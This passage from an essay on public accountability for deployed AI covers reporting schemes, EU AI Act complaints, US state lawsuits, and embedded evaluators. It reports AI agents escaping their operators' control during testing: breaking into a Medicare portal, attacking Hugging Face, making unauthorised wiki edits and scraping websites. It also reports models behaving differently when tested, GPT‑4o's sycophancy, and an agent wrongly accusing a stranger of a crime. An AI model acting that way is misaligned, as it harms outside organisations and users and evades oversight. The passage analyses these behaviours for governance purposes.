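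People who don't use the system need another way to report harm, because they have no account and no report button. When an AI agent messages a stranger, the message could name the system and include a link for reporting problems. Someone an agent had wrongly accused of a crime, for example, could then at least find out which company to contact.

### Operators who ignore findings and projects that run out of money

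An operator has reason to ignore even good evidence of a fault if the fault is expensive to fix or popular with other users. Dai and colleagues accept that their scheme can't compel anyone to act. An operator could reduce the problem by publishing in advance how it would respond to particular results, so that people could check whether it did. It might promise, for example, to explain any confirmed pattern of serious harm within two weeks, and to withdraw an update if reports of such harm doubled after its release and a check of transcripts supported them.

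Such a promise is more credible if an outside body also receives the reports, because the operator then can't deny that the pattern exists. The outside body could publish its findings or pass them to a regulator. Some laws already give individuals a right to complain directly to a regulator.

Outside bodies are vulnerable to funding problems. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped delivery workers find errors in their pay, no longer exists. In November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the YouTube study, cut 30 per cent of its staff and closed its advocacy division, though a spokesman said that advocacy was still "a central tenet" of its work (Silicon Republic, *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*, 2024). Interruptions are particularly damaging to a reporting scheme because analysts need earlier reports to tell whether a fault is new.

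FairFare also depends on a commercial service called Argyle to obtain drivers' records. It would lose this supply if Argyle raised its prices or Uber blocked access. FairFare's developers plan to build their own way to collect the data. They have also published the tool's code, so another group could continue the work if they stopped.

Public funding has kept VAERS running for more than thirty years and would suit an AI scheme too, although a government that disliked the findings could withdraw it. A levy on operators might be safer, because if the law fixed the amount and a public body collected it, an operator couldn't stop paying when the reports became embarrassing.

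## Complaints, lawsuits and other ways to force a correction

A reporting scheme can show that an AI system is harming people without obliging the operator to act. Contestation can go further. It means challenging a decision already made, whether through a complaint, organised pressure, a regulator or a court. Some of these routes don't require the company to respond. Anyone can write to OpenAI about an update, for example, but OpenAI doesn't have to reply. A court, however, can order a company to hand over its test results and punish it for refusing.

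Abiri thinks people need a "credible second look", in which someone impartial reconsiders the decision by a known deadline, explains the outcome and can remedy a wrong decision. The remedy should correct the rule as well as the individual result. Suppose a safety filter locks a nurse out of a chatbot because she asked about overdoses. Restoring her account helps her, but the filter will lock out the next nurse who asks unless somebody changes it.

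### Why consultation also needs open challenge

Nobody can settle in advance what the public interest requires of an AI system. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that almost everyone wants AI to be fair and safe, but people disagree about what that means for, say, political persuasion. A company that consults the public still chooses whom to ask and what to ask about. A poll measures what most people want and can miss a threat that only a minority experiences. A citizens' assembly aims at agreement, which is easier to reach if the people who would object are absent or the awkward question is left off the agenda.

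Cohen and Suzor would let people outside a decision-making process reopen its results. The prospect of a challenge also gives decision-makers a reason to be careful beforehand. Cohen and Suzor want contestation alongside consultation, and accept that not every decision should be open to challenge by everyone. They argue that contestation works only if affected people can organise, power is divided, and information comes from more than one source.

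Organising matters because one person seldom has the time, money or expertise to take on a large company. Most formal appeals are designed for individuals, such as a user whose post a platform has removed. Group lawsuits are also difficult, because claimants usually need an existing legal right, proof that the company caused the harm, and often evidence of each person's loss. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users because it lacked evidence of each person's loss.

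Without formal routes, influence goes to groups that can cause a scandal or bring in revenue. Cohen and Suzor describe a better outcome in Australia, where the government used an automated scheme known as robodebt to demand repayment of supposed welfare debts. It took complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press reports, a class action, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission to expose the scheme's errors and illegality. The government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful only about three years after the scheme's full launch in 2016.

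Dividing power gives challengers more than one place to apply pressure. OpenAI seemed to have divided power in November 2023, when the board of its non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman. Staff and investors forced his return within days. Cohen and Suzor note that the board never gave clear, persuasive reasons for the dismissal. They attribute this partly to its power to remove him outright, which gave it little incentive to explain itself.

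They prefer a larger number of partly independent people who check one another. In an example they take from the criminologist John Braithwaite, a drug company's chief executive must personally sign any decision to overrule a quality control manager. A similar rule would have been useful in April 2025, when OpenAI launched its GPT‑4o update despite some expert testers' doubts, because an executive would have had to sign that decision.

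Such people also need protection from dismissal. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner. Members of the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company failed to consult them about Taser-equipped drones for schools.

People need independent information because they can't challenge a decision they know only from the operator's account. Cohen and Suzor suggest independent auditors, public incident reports, and a right to request company records modelled on freedom of information laws.

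### Bovens's test of accountability

Cohen and Suzor's conditions help to explain when people can mount a challenge. A definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, helps to judge what the challenge achieves. In "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007), he describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. It has three parts:

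- **Information.** The forum learns what the actor did.
- **Debate.** The forum can question the actor, who must justify the conduct.
- **Consequences.** The forum passes judgement, and the actor may suffer for it.

OpenAI's handling of the GPT‑4o update meets only part of this test. The company published a fairly full account of its mistake, but it decided what to include. It did not have to answer users' questions, and users could penalize it only through bad publicity or by cancelling their subscriptions.

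*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's test to several arrangements for governing AI, including one that concerns COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, but required written warnings about its limitations and said that it must not determine the sentence. The court imposed consequences without full information, and defendants still can't inspect the calculation.

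The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does much better with medical devices that use AI. It reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of reported harm. Its advisory committees question manufacturers in public, and it can order a recall. Rost rates its accountability as strong, though this is one analyst's judgement. Most of the devices are narrow tools, such as programs that read scans. A general-purpose model is harder to inspect because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it. Still, the FDA's record shows that a public body can meet all three of Bovens's conditions for AI products already in use.

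### Who can complain under the EU's AI Act

Article 85 of the EU AI Act allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to the relevant authority. According to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, complainants don't have to show a special interest in the case. A July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Complaints about ChatGPT or Claude therefore generally go to the AI Office, with exceptions for certain sectors.

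The right to complain is weak because the authority only has to take complaints "into account", according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires complainants to identify themselves and describe the alleged breach. They receive a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit, but it doesn't promise them a decision or a date. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't, but individuals have no such deadline to rely on.

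The complaint form also excludes Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that supply general-purpose models. Under these articles, the makers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), only a "downstream provider", a business that has built its own AI system on someone else's model, can formally complain about breaches of these articles.

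A start-up that sells a tutoring tool built on an OpenAI model can therefore complain that OpenAI failed to assess the model's risks, but a pupil harmed by the tool cannot. The start-up may not want to complain, because few small businesses will readily accuse a supplier they depend on, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the accused company can gain access to the case file.

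Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. For example, if an employer rejects a job applicant on the basis of a high-risk AI system, the applicant can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The employer, not the company that made the model, must answer. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so nobody can use it to make OpenAI explain why it changed ChatGPT.

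Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. The AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors and shareholders. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists breaches of the rules on general-purpose models among the matters these people can report. An OpenAI engineer can therefore formally report a failure that an OpenAI user has no formal way to complain about.

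There is a reasonable case for this restriction, since engineers and business customers are more likely than users to know whether a company has tested its model properly, but users can often better describe what the model did to them. Opening the channel to users would bring in many poor complaints, which the AI Office could group and sample much as the administrator of a reporting scheme would.

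More fundamentally, people can complain only about a breach of the law. The AI Act bans certain harmful forms of manipulation and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It doesn't require an operator to consult users before an update, or to keep running a model they depend on. People who lost GPT‑4o would therefore have had no grounds for complaint under the Act, however good the complaints procedure was.

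### What the European Commission has done since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines, including those for refusing to supply information, can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

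On paper, this satisfies all of Bovens's conditions, but the company is accountable to the Commission, and the people affected have no guaranteed part in the debate. According to *Recital 162* in the Act's preamble, the AI Office can investigate on its own initiative or when national authorities ask it to.

So far the Commission has used the mildest of these powers. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.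 The Commission could still argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their models. It has not yet publicly forced a change to any released model, though four months is too short to judge a new enforcement system.

### How Italy changed ChatGPT in four weeks

An older European law has had a clearer effect. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a lack of information for users, a doubtful legal basis for training on personal data, and no check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding fuller privacy notices, a question about users' ages, and a form that let people in Europe object to training on their data.

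The regulator could stop the service before it had finished its investigation, so delaying was worse for OpenAI than complying. But Italians who relied on ChatGPT lost it for four weeks without being asked. A temporary halt is also cruder than a rollback, since it removes the whole service to correct a few faults.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which the Italian authority relied, also gives individuals stronger rights than the AI Act does. Someone who complains about the use of their data can go to court if the authority doesn't report on the progress or outcome within three months. Parliament and the member states could have copied that rule into Article 85 of the AI Act. But the GDPR covers only personal data, so it is of little use to people who object to a model's flattery or its withdrawal.

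### Lawsuits by American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". The definition is narrow, mainly covering death or injury, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that increases catastrophic risk. An update that makes a model sycophantic, or a false tip to the police, would probably not qualify. People who report an incident have no right to a decision, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

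Attorneys general have been more active under general consumer law. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive practices, negligence and other wrongs over ChatGPT. The suit seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It also asks the court to stop the disputed practices in Florida. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that by November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

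California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing, after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI says Bonta has singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

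The investigation has already produced information that no survey or user report could have supplied. In Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. His office announced the investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. The public had the higher figure within about seven weeks.

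The consequences are harder to predict, partly because the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California can seek $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a violation for every Californian the company misled, the total could be enormous. An order to change how OpenAI tests and monitors its agents would probably matter more than the money, though it would affect released systems only indirectly.

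A final judgment could take years. Californian counties and cities sued makers of lead paint under public nuisance law in 2000, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. That case was unusually slow. A judge can also issue a temporary order much sooner if the state shows an urgent need. But ChatGPT's models change several times a year, so a ruling about one version may come long after OpenAI has retired it. Orders about testing, warnings or protections for children would last longer because they can apply to every later version.

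In California, only the attorney general and certain county and city lawyers can bring such a case on the state's behalf. The consumer group Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* records two attempts to persuade Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI still deserved its non-profit status. The group could not force him to do so. Bonta later examined OpenAI's restructuring, and in October 2025 he allowed it to proceed on conditions that included safety oversight. It is impossible to tell how much the group's requests contributed.

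Private individuals can sue for harm to themselves. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. The lawsuit may well have sped up the change, but OpenAI also faced press coverage and questions from regulators, and no court ordered it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

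The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices throughout the United States. Anyone can send it a complaint, but the FTC alone decides whether to investigate. It can demand documents and sworn testimony, then sue or negotiate a settlement that binds the company for years. Its inquiry into AI companies had produced no public charge or order by early December 2026.

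Such an inquiry can have severe consequences for a deployed AI system. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, because its system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, so the order came too late for the customers its staff had followed or searched.

The routes differ most in who can start them and how quickly they can affect a system in use.

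| Route | Who can start it | What it can compel | Time taken | Change to a deployed frontier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 85 | Anyone | Nothing by itself | No deadline for a decision | None publicly known |
| Commission inquiry into a model | The Commission | Documents, access, changes, withdrawal, fines | Two months on requests for information | None so far |
| Italian data protection order, 2023 | The regulator | A halt to data processing | Four weeks | New notices, age question and objection form |
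| Private lawsuit | Someone with a legal claim | Damages, sometimes an order | Often years | Parental controls, perhaps in part |
| State lawsuit | The attorney general or, in California, certain county and city lawyers | Evidence, orders, penalties | Florida's filed six months ago | None by court order |
| FTC inquiry | The FTC | Evidence, then an order through settlement or court | Still under way | None so far |

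The Italian order succeeded because the regulator could interrupt the service while it investigated. A large fine several years later gives a company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't protect people from a fault harming them now. A regulator that could order a temporary rollback would have much of the Italian authority's speed without having to close the whole service.

### Whether elected institutions make participation unnecessary

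A defender of representative government can accept all these faults and still think that legislatures, regulators and courts should control AI, and that weak laws should be replaced with better ones. Voters elect legislators on equal terms, whereas the people who join a campaign or answer an operator's survey largely select themselves. Legislatures can weigh AI against other concerns, courts can protect minorities from legislatures, and citizens don't have to study AI themselves. Himmelreich's preference for making existing government more democratic belongs to this tradition.

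This argument is persuasive about who should make binding rules, but representative institutions can have the final word and still need public participation. California's voters elected Bonta and can replace him, so he has a better claim to act for them than a thousand people whom OpenAI recruited. Abiri similarly wants the rules for powerful AI systems to come from bodies already recognised by a political community, such as legislatures and agencies. But he would also have those bodies take public input when they adopt the rules, publish their reasons, revise the rules regularly, and give people a way to petition for changes and get a response.

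Complaints and lawsuits also have gaps that elections don't fill, including jurisdiction. A Florida court can protect people in Florida, but a user in Kenya can't vote for its judges or for the attorney general who brought the case. Sometimes the benefits spread, as when OpenAI offered its objection form across Europe after an Italian order. But a bad rule can spread too, and people abroad then have to live with a decision by a government they can't remove. A Kenyan regulator could act for Kenyans, but it has much less power over OpenAI than the European Commission has.

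Legal routes are also slow. OpenAI withdrew the GPT‑4o update within days of the first complaints, while no legal route in the table produced a change in less than four weeks. Legislatures take even longer. Even a regulator with emergency powers would need early evidence of harm, and much of that evidence has to come from users and other affected people. Their participation would therefore be useful even if officials made every decision.

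Enforcement also depends on politics. An attorney general may sue a company because voters are angry with it, or spare one because it employs many voters. The FTC's chairman helps manage the Trump administration's relations with the companies his agency is investigating. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, discusses the related danger of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is meant to regulate. It describes a friendly Senate hearing in 2023 at which Altman and other industry representatives agreed that regulation was needed and politicians seemed content to let the companies draft it.

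Direct participation is vulnerable to the same pressures, because companies can fund user groups and governments can choose which campaigners to invite. Political dependence is therefore a reason to have several routes to a correction, rather than to replace elected institutions with participatory ones.

### Sharing power between agencies and affected groups

Co-governance combines the two, with agencies and members of the public sharing power. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* lists three features: the public holds part of the authority to decide, has some control over the agenda, and meets regularly over months or years. An election or a single citizens' assembly lacks the regular meetings, and a consultation usually lacks all three features.

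The chapter's best example is participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Each year more than 14,000 of the city's 1.3 million people took part in neighbourhood meetings and larger assemblies, which decided how to spend over 10 per cent of the budget. The local legislature approved the choices, and citizens' groups then checked whether the city carried them out. Research cited in the chapter found less corruption and less political use of public money. This seems to be because residents knew what their districts needed and could see whether the city had built a promised drain or road.

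Two differences weaken the comparison with AI: a road is easier to inspect than an AI model, and Porto Alegre's residents shared a city government, which ChatGPT's users don't. The arrangement also depended on politicians' support, and the city suspended it in 2017 under a new mayor. The chapter's American examples from AI are weaker still. For one policy report, a federal agency received 332 public comments and held two public events, but it was only consulting the public, because it kept control of both the agenda and the decision.

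Britain already has a more modest model. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, government-designated consumer organisations can file a "super-complaint" about a market that is harming consumers, and the competition regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. In September 2018 the charity Citizens Advice complained that companies were overcharging loyal customers, and the regulator replied that December. From January 2022 home and motor insurers could no longer charge renewing customers more than new ones. The complaint was only partly responsible for this change, since the financial regulator had also studied insurance prices itself.

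Patients' groups, unions and disability organisations could have a similar right for AI, letting them demand a reasoned answer from the AI Office, which must already give one to national authorities within four months. The groups would control part of the Office's agenda, while officials would keep the power to investigate and punish. For urgent harm, the law could require the Office to say within days whether it will order a temporary rollback.

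If the agency chose the qualifying groups by invitation, it could leave out its critics, so Cohen and Suzor favour objective criteria for admission. A group might have to show, for instance, that it was independent of the industry and consulted the people it spoke for. People who use a chatbot alone for companionship would still have no obvious organisation to complain for them. The agency could let a minimum number of individuals file jointly, with their names hidden from the operator, so that they could demand an answer without first forming an organisation.

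## What the public can know, and how fast it can act

A right to complain or sue is of little use to people who don't know anything has gone wrong. ChatGPT's users discovered GPT‑4o's flattery because it appeared in their own conversations, but other failures are invisible to users. Sceptics about public input argue more generally that most people know too little about AI systems to judge decisions about them, and that by the time they have learned enough, the systems have changed.

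### Which failures outsiders can detect

Users can detect a fault when it appears in front of them and they know what a good answer looks like. A doctor recognises a wrong dose in her notes, and a Welsh speaker recognises bad Welsh. A political slant is harder to detect, because each answer may be defensible on its own and a pattern shows only across thousands of conversations. If an agent enters a stranger's computer system without permission, its user may see no sign of it.

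OpenAI's agents did this at least twice in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running them internally, without the safeguards of its released models, so neither incident was a failure of a deployed product. But a deployed agent can also act where its users can't see, and outsiders would then find it just as hard to find out.

On 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, and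 the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Australians learned of the breach from their government. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September, more than three months after the breach. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, but patients would have had no way of knowing if it had.

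The other incident came to light much faster because the victim had skilled security staff. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the timeline. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it announced this a day later. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, published by iTnews, quotes sources who said that the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted by then.

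Outsiders with the right skills can sometimes find incidents that nobody has told them about. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes how two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the open web in late August for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German wiki for programmers. They had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks without disclosing it.

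| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o's flattery | From 24 April 2025 | Users | From users' posts, within days |
| German wiki | May 2026 | OpenAI, and separately two outside researchers | From the press, on 4 September |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI | From the Australian government, by 24 September |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face | From Hugging Face on 16 July, and from OpenAI on 21 July |

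One disclosure can lead to others. After reports of the Australian breach, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security began its own search and within days found that OpenAI's agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 organisations' websites (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). Such searches can find only incidents that leave traces outsiders can reach, so their counts are minimums. California needed an official investigation to learn that OpenAI had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times.

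### Lippmann, Dewey and the wisdom of groups

Two American writers argued in the 1920s about how much the public can know. The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) that modern life had become too complicated for citizens to master the facts behind most public questions. He said that he himself couldn't find the time to do what democratic theory expected of him. He wanted insiders, advised by experts, to govern. The public would step in only when the insiders failed to settle a problem, and would do so by backing one side. People could choose a side by simple outward signs, such as which party was least willing to submit its claims to an inquiry.

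The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) but rejected the remedy. He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He argued that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with interests of its own. He wanted experts to investigate and publish the facts, and citizens to judge what those facts meant for their common life.

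GPT‑4o's flattery supports Dewey, since OpenAI's measurements looked fine and the people using the product found the problem. Lippmann seems right about the Medicare breach, which no Australian patient could have felt. But the breach also exposes a weakness in leaving matters to insiders, because those at OpenAI knew about it for four weeks before telling the agency concerned. People can judge that delay without understanding how an AI agent works, and it would count against the company under Lippmann's own test of openness to inquiry. Both men's accounts of the public's role depend on disclosure.

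Some defenders of democracy make the stronger claim that large and varied groups often judge better than a few experts. The Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest version, a theorem, in 1785. If 101 people independently judge a question with a right and a wrong answer, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Enlarging the group therefore makes the majority more likely to be right when people are even slightly reliable, and less likely when most of them share a mistake.

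Another version relies on a group's variety instead of its size. In "Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers" (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated problem-solvers who searched for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle, each using a different set of steps. A team chosen at random usually beat a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals searched in similar ways and got stuck in the same places. Landemore built on this result in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013). The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem accompanying the simulation was trivial and couldn't support conclusions about real groups.

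Thompson's criticism is a good reason not to treat the superiority of diverse groups as proved, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that a diverse group can find faults that experts miss. OpenAI's expert testers weren't looking for sycophancy in particular, and adding more testers with the same instructions might not have helped. Hundreds of millions of users, with different problems and different ideas of a good answer, tried things that the testers hadn't. But that variety helps only with faults that users can see, and ChatGPT users couldn't see the breach in Canberra.

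### Tone, a biological safeguard and an emergency shutdown

Most decisions about a released system combine a question of fact with a judgement about which risks are acceptable. In DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz, who campaigns for citizens' assemblies, assigns the factual question of what is possible to experts and the question of what is desirable to public deliberation. The two overlap somewhat, because experts must decide how much evidence they need before calling a model safe, and their answer depends partly on whether they think a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. The division still helps show where public judgement is most valuable.

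**Acceptable tone.** The public knows most of the relevant facts about tone. People can tell whether a chatbot patronises or flatters them, and no qualification makes one adult's preference for bluntness more correct than another's. Dewey wrote that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches, but a comfortable shoe can still damage a foot. OpenAI's test users liked the sycophantic GPT‑4o. Researchers would need to follow users over time to learn whether months of flattery makes people more dependent or more deluded. If it does, people can then decide how much of that harm to risk for a friendlier assistant.

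An operator may block questions that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Users can't tell whether this safeguard works, and anyone who finds a gap in it shouldn't publish the details. Biologists and security specialists have to estimate how much help the model would give and how often the safeguard would fail. Suppose they conclude that a stricter version would halve the danger but wrongly refuse 2,000 questions a day from nurses, students and researchers. They can't determine from their expertise alone whether that trade-off is worthwhile. ChatGPT's users shouldn't decide alone either, because an epidemic would also reach people who have never used it.

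If an AI agent is attacking other organisations' systems, the engineers on duty must decide within minutes whether to shut it down, using logs that outsiders cannot read, so a public vote would be impractical. But a shutdown can also cause harm when hospitals or blind users depend on the same system, and the public can decide beforehand how much interruption to accept for a given level of danger. As with an urgent security fix, people can also judge the decision afterwards, but only if the operator kept the evidence and someone independent has seen it.

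### Evaluators with inside access as the public's proxies

Some facts are too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, so the public may need someone to examine them on its behalf. Evaluators with the inside access that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 could do this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) assigned them to check that companies keep their safety commitments and to report incidents. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

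Inside access addresses a gap in external testing. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluation company and would benefit from more work for evaluators, but the incident's timing supports its argument.

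The investigation of that incident also shows that what outside researchers can learn depends heavily on their terms of access. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study what its agents had done, but only between 7 and 13 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They found that most of the agents were trying to learn how a test was scored, not to steal the answers, as many people had believed. They also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They couldn't investigate why OpenAI took a week to notice the incident, which matters more to a future victim. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has since said that investigators should be able to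 run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff.

By 15 October Anthropic had given a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that their access falls short of what Altman had promised. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". This is less than the employee-equivalent access Apollo had called essential in September, though OpenAI agreed that Apollo may explain publicly what limits its work.

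The public cannot choose, instruct or dismiss METR or Apollo, as people normally can with a proxy, because the companies appoint the evaluators. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because in December 2025 it announced a large partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. Anthropic would need to show that Accenture's evaluators are well separated from that business.

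Critics also doubt the independence of the non-profit groups. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with catastrophic risks, and that people move between them and the AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties don't show that any finding was wrong, and few people can examine a frontier model without having worked near people who build such models. But the ties may leave a whole profession with similar assumptions, the same weakness as Hong and Page's team of experts.

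Anthropic's own ideas for legislation would partly remedy this. In June it proposed that developers of the most capable models should have to hire an evaluator without financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, a rating and assignment system would govern the choice, to prevent companies from "evaluator shopping", or picking the most lenient evaluator. A public body that assigned evaluators, and paid them from a levy on the companies, would remove much of the suspicion. Because no such system exists, Anthropic had to choose METR itself.

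The companies also set the thresholds. An evaluator can check whether a model exceeds the level of risk at which Anthropic has promised to act, but Anthropic decides what that level is. Landemore and Tang object that this can't reassure a rival company, and it shouldn't reassure the public either, because experts have no special authority on how much danger to accept. Evaluators could report the size of a risk while a legislature, advised by a citizens' panel, decided how large a risk to allow.

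METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic, which is much better than reporting only to the company, although Anthropic can still require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A regulator could receive the unredacted version. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor answers to a public authority that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

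Even excellent evaluators would cover only part of what the public needs to know. Apollo's pilot looks for models that try to subvert human control, and SecureBio specialises in biological threats. No evaluator in these schemes is mainly responsible for finding out whether a chatbot misunderstands a dialect or isolates lonely people, so user reports would still be necessary.

### Whether public decisions can keep up

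Amodei also raises the speed objection in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard and AI to the faster world around him. Treebeard, a sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, needs a whole day to greet another tree, and two hobbits try to rouse him before an army cuts down his forest.

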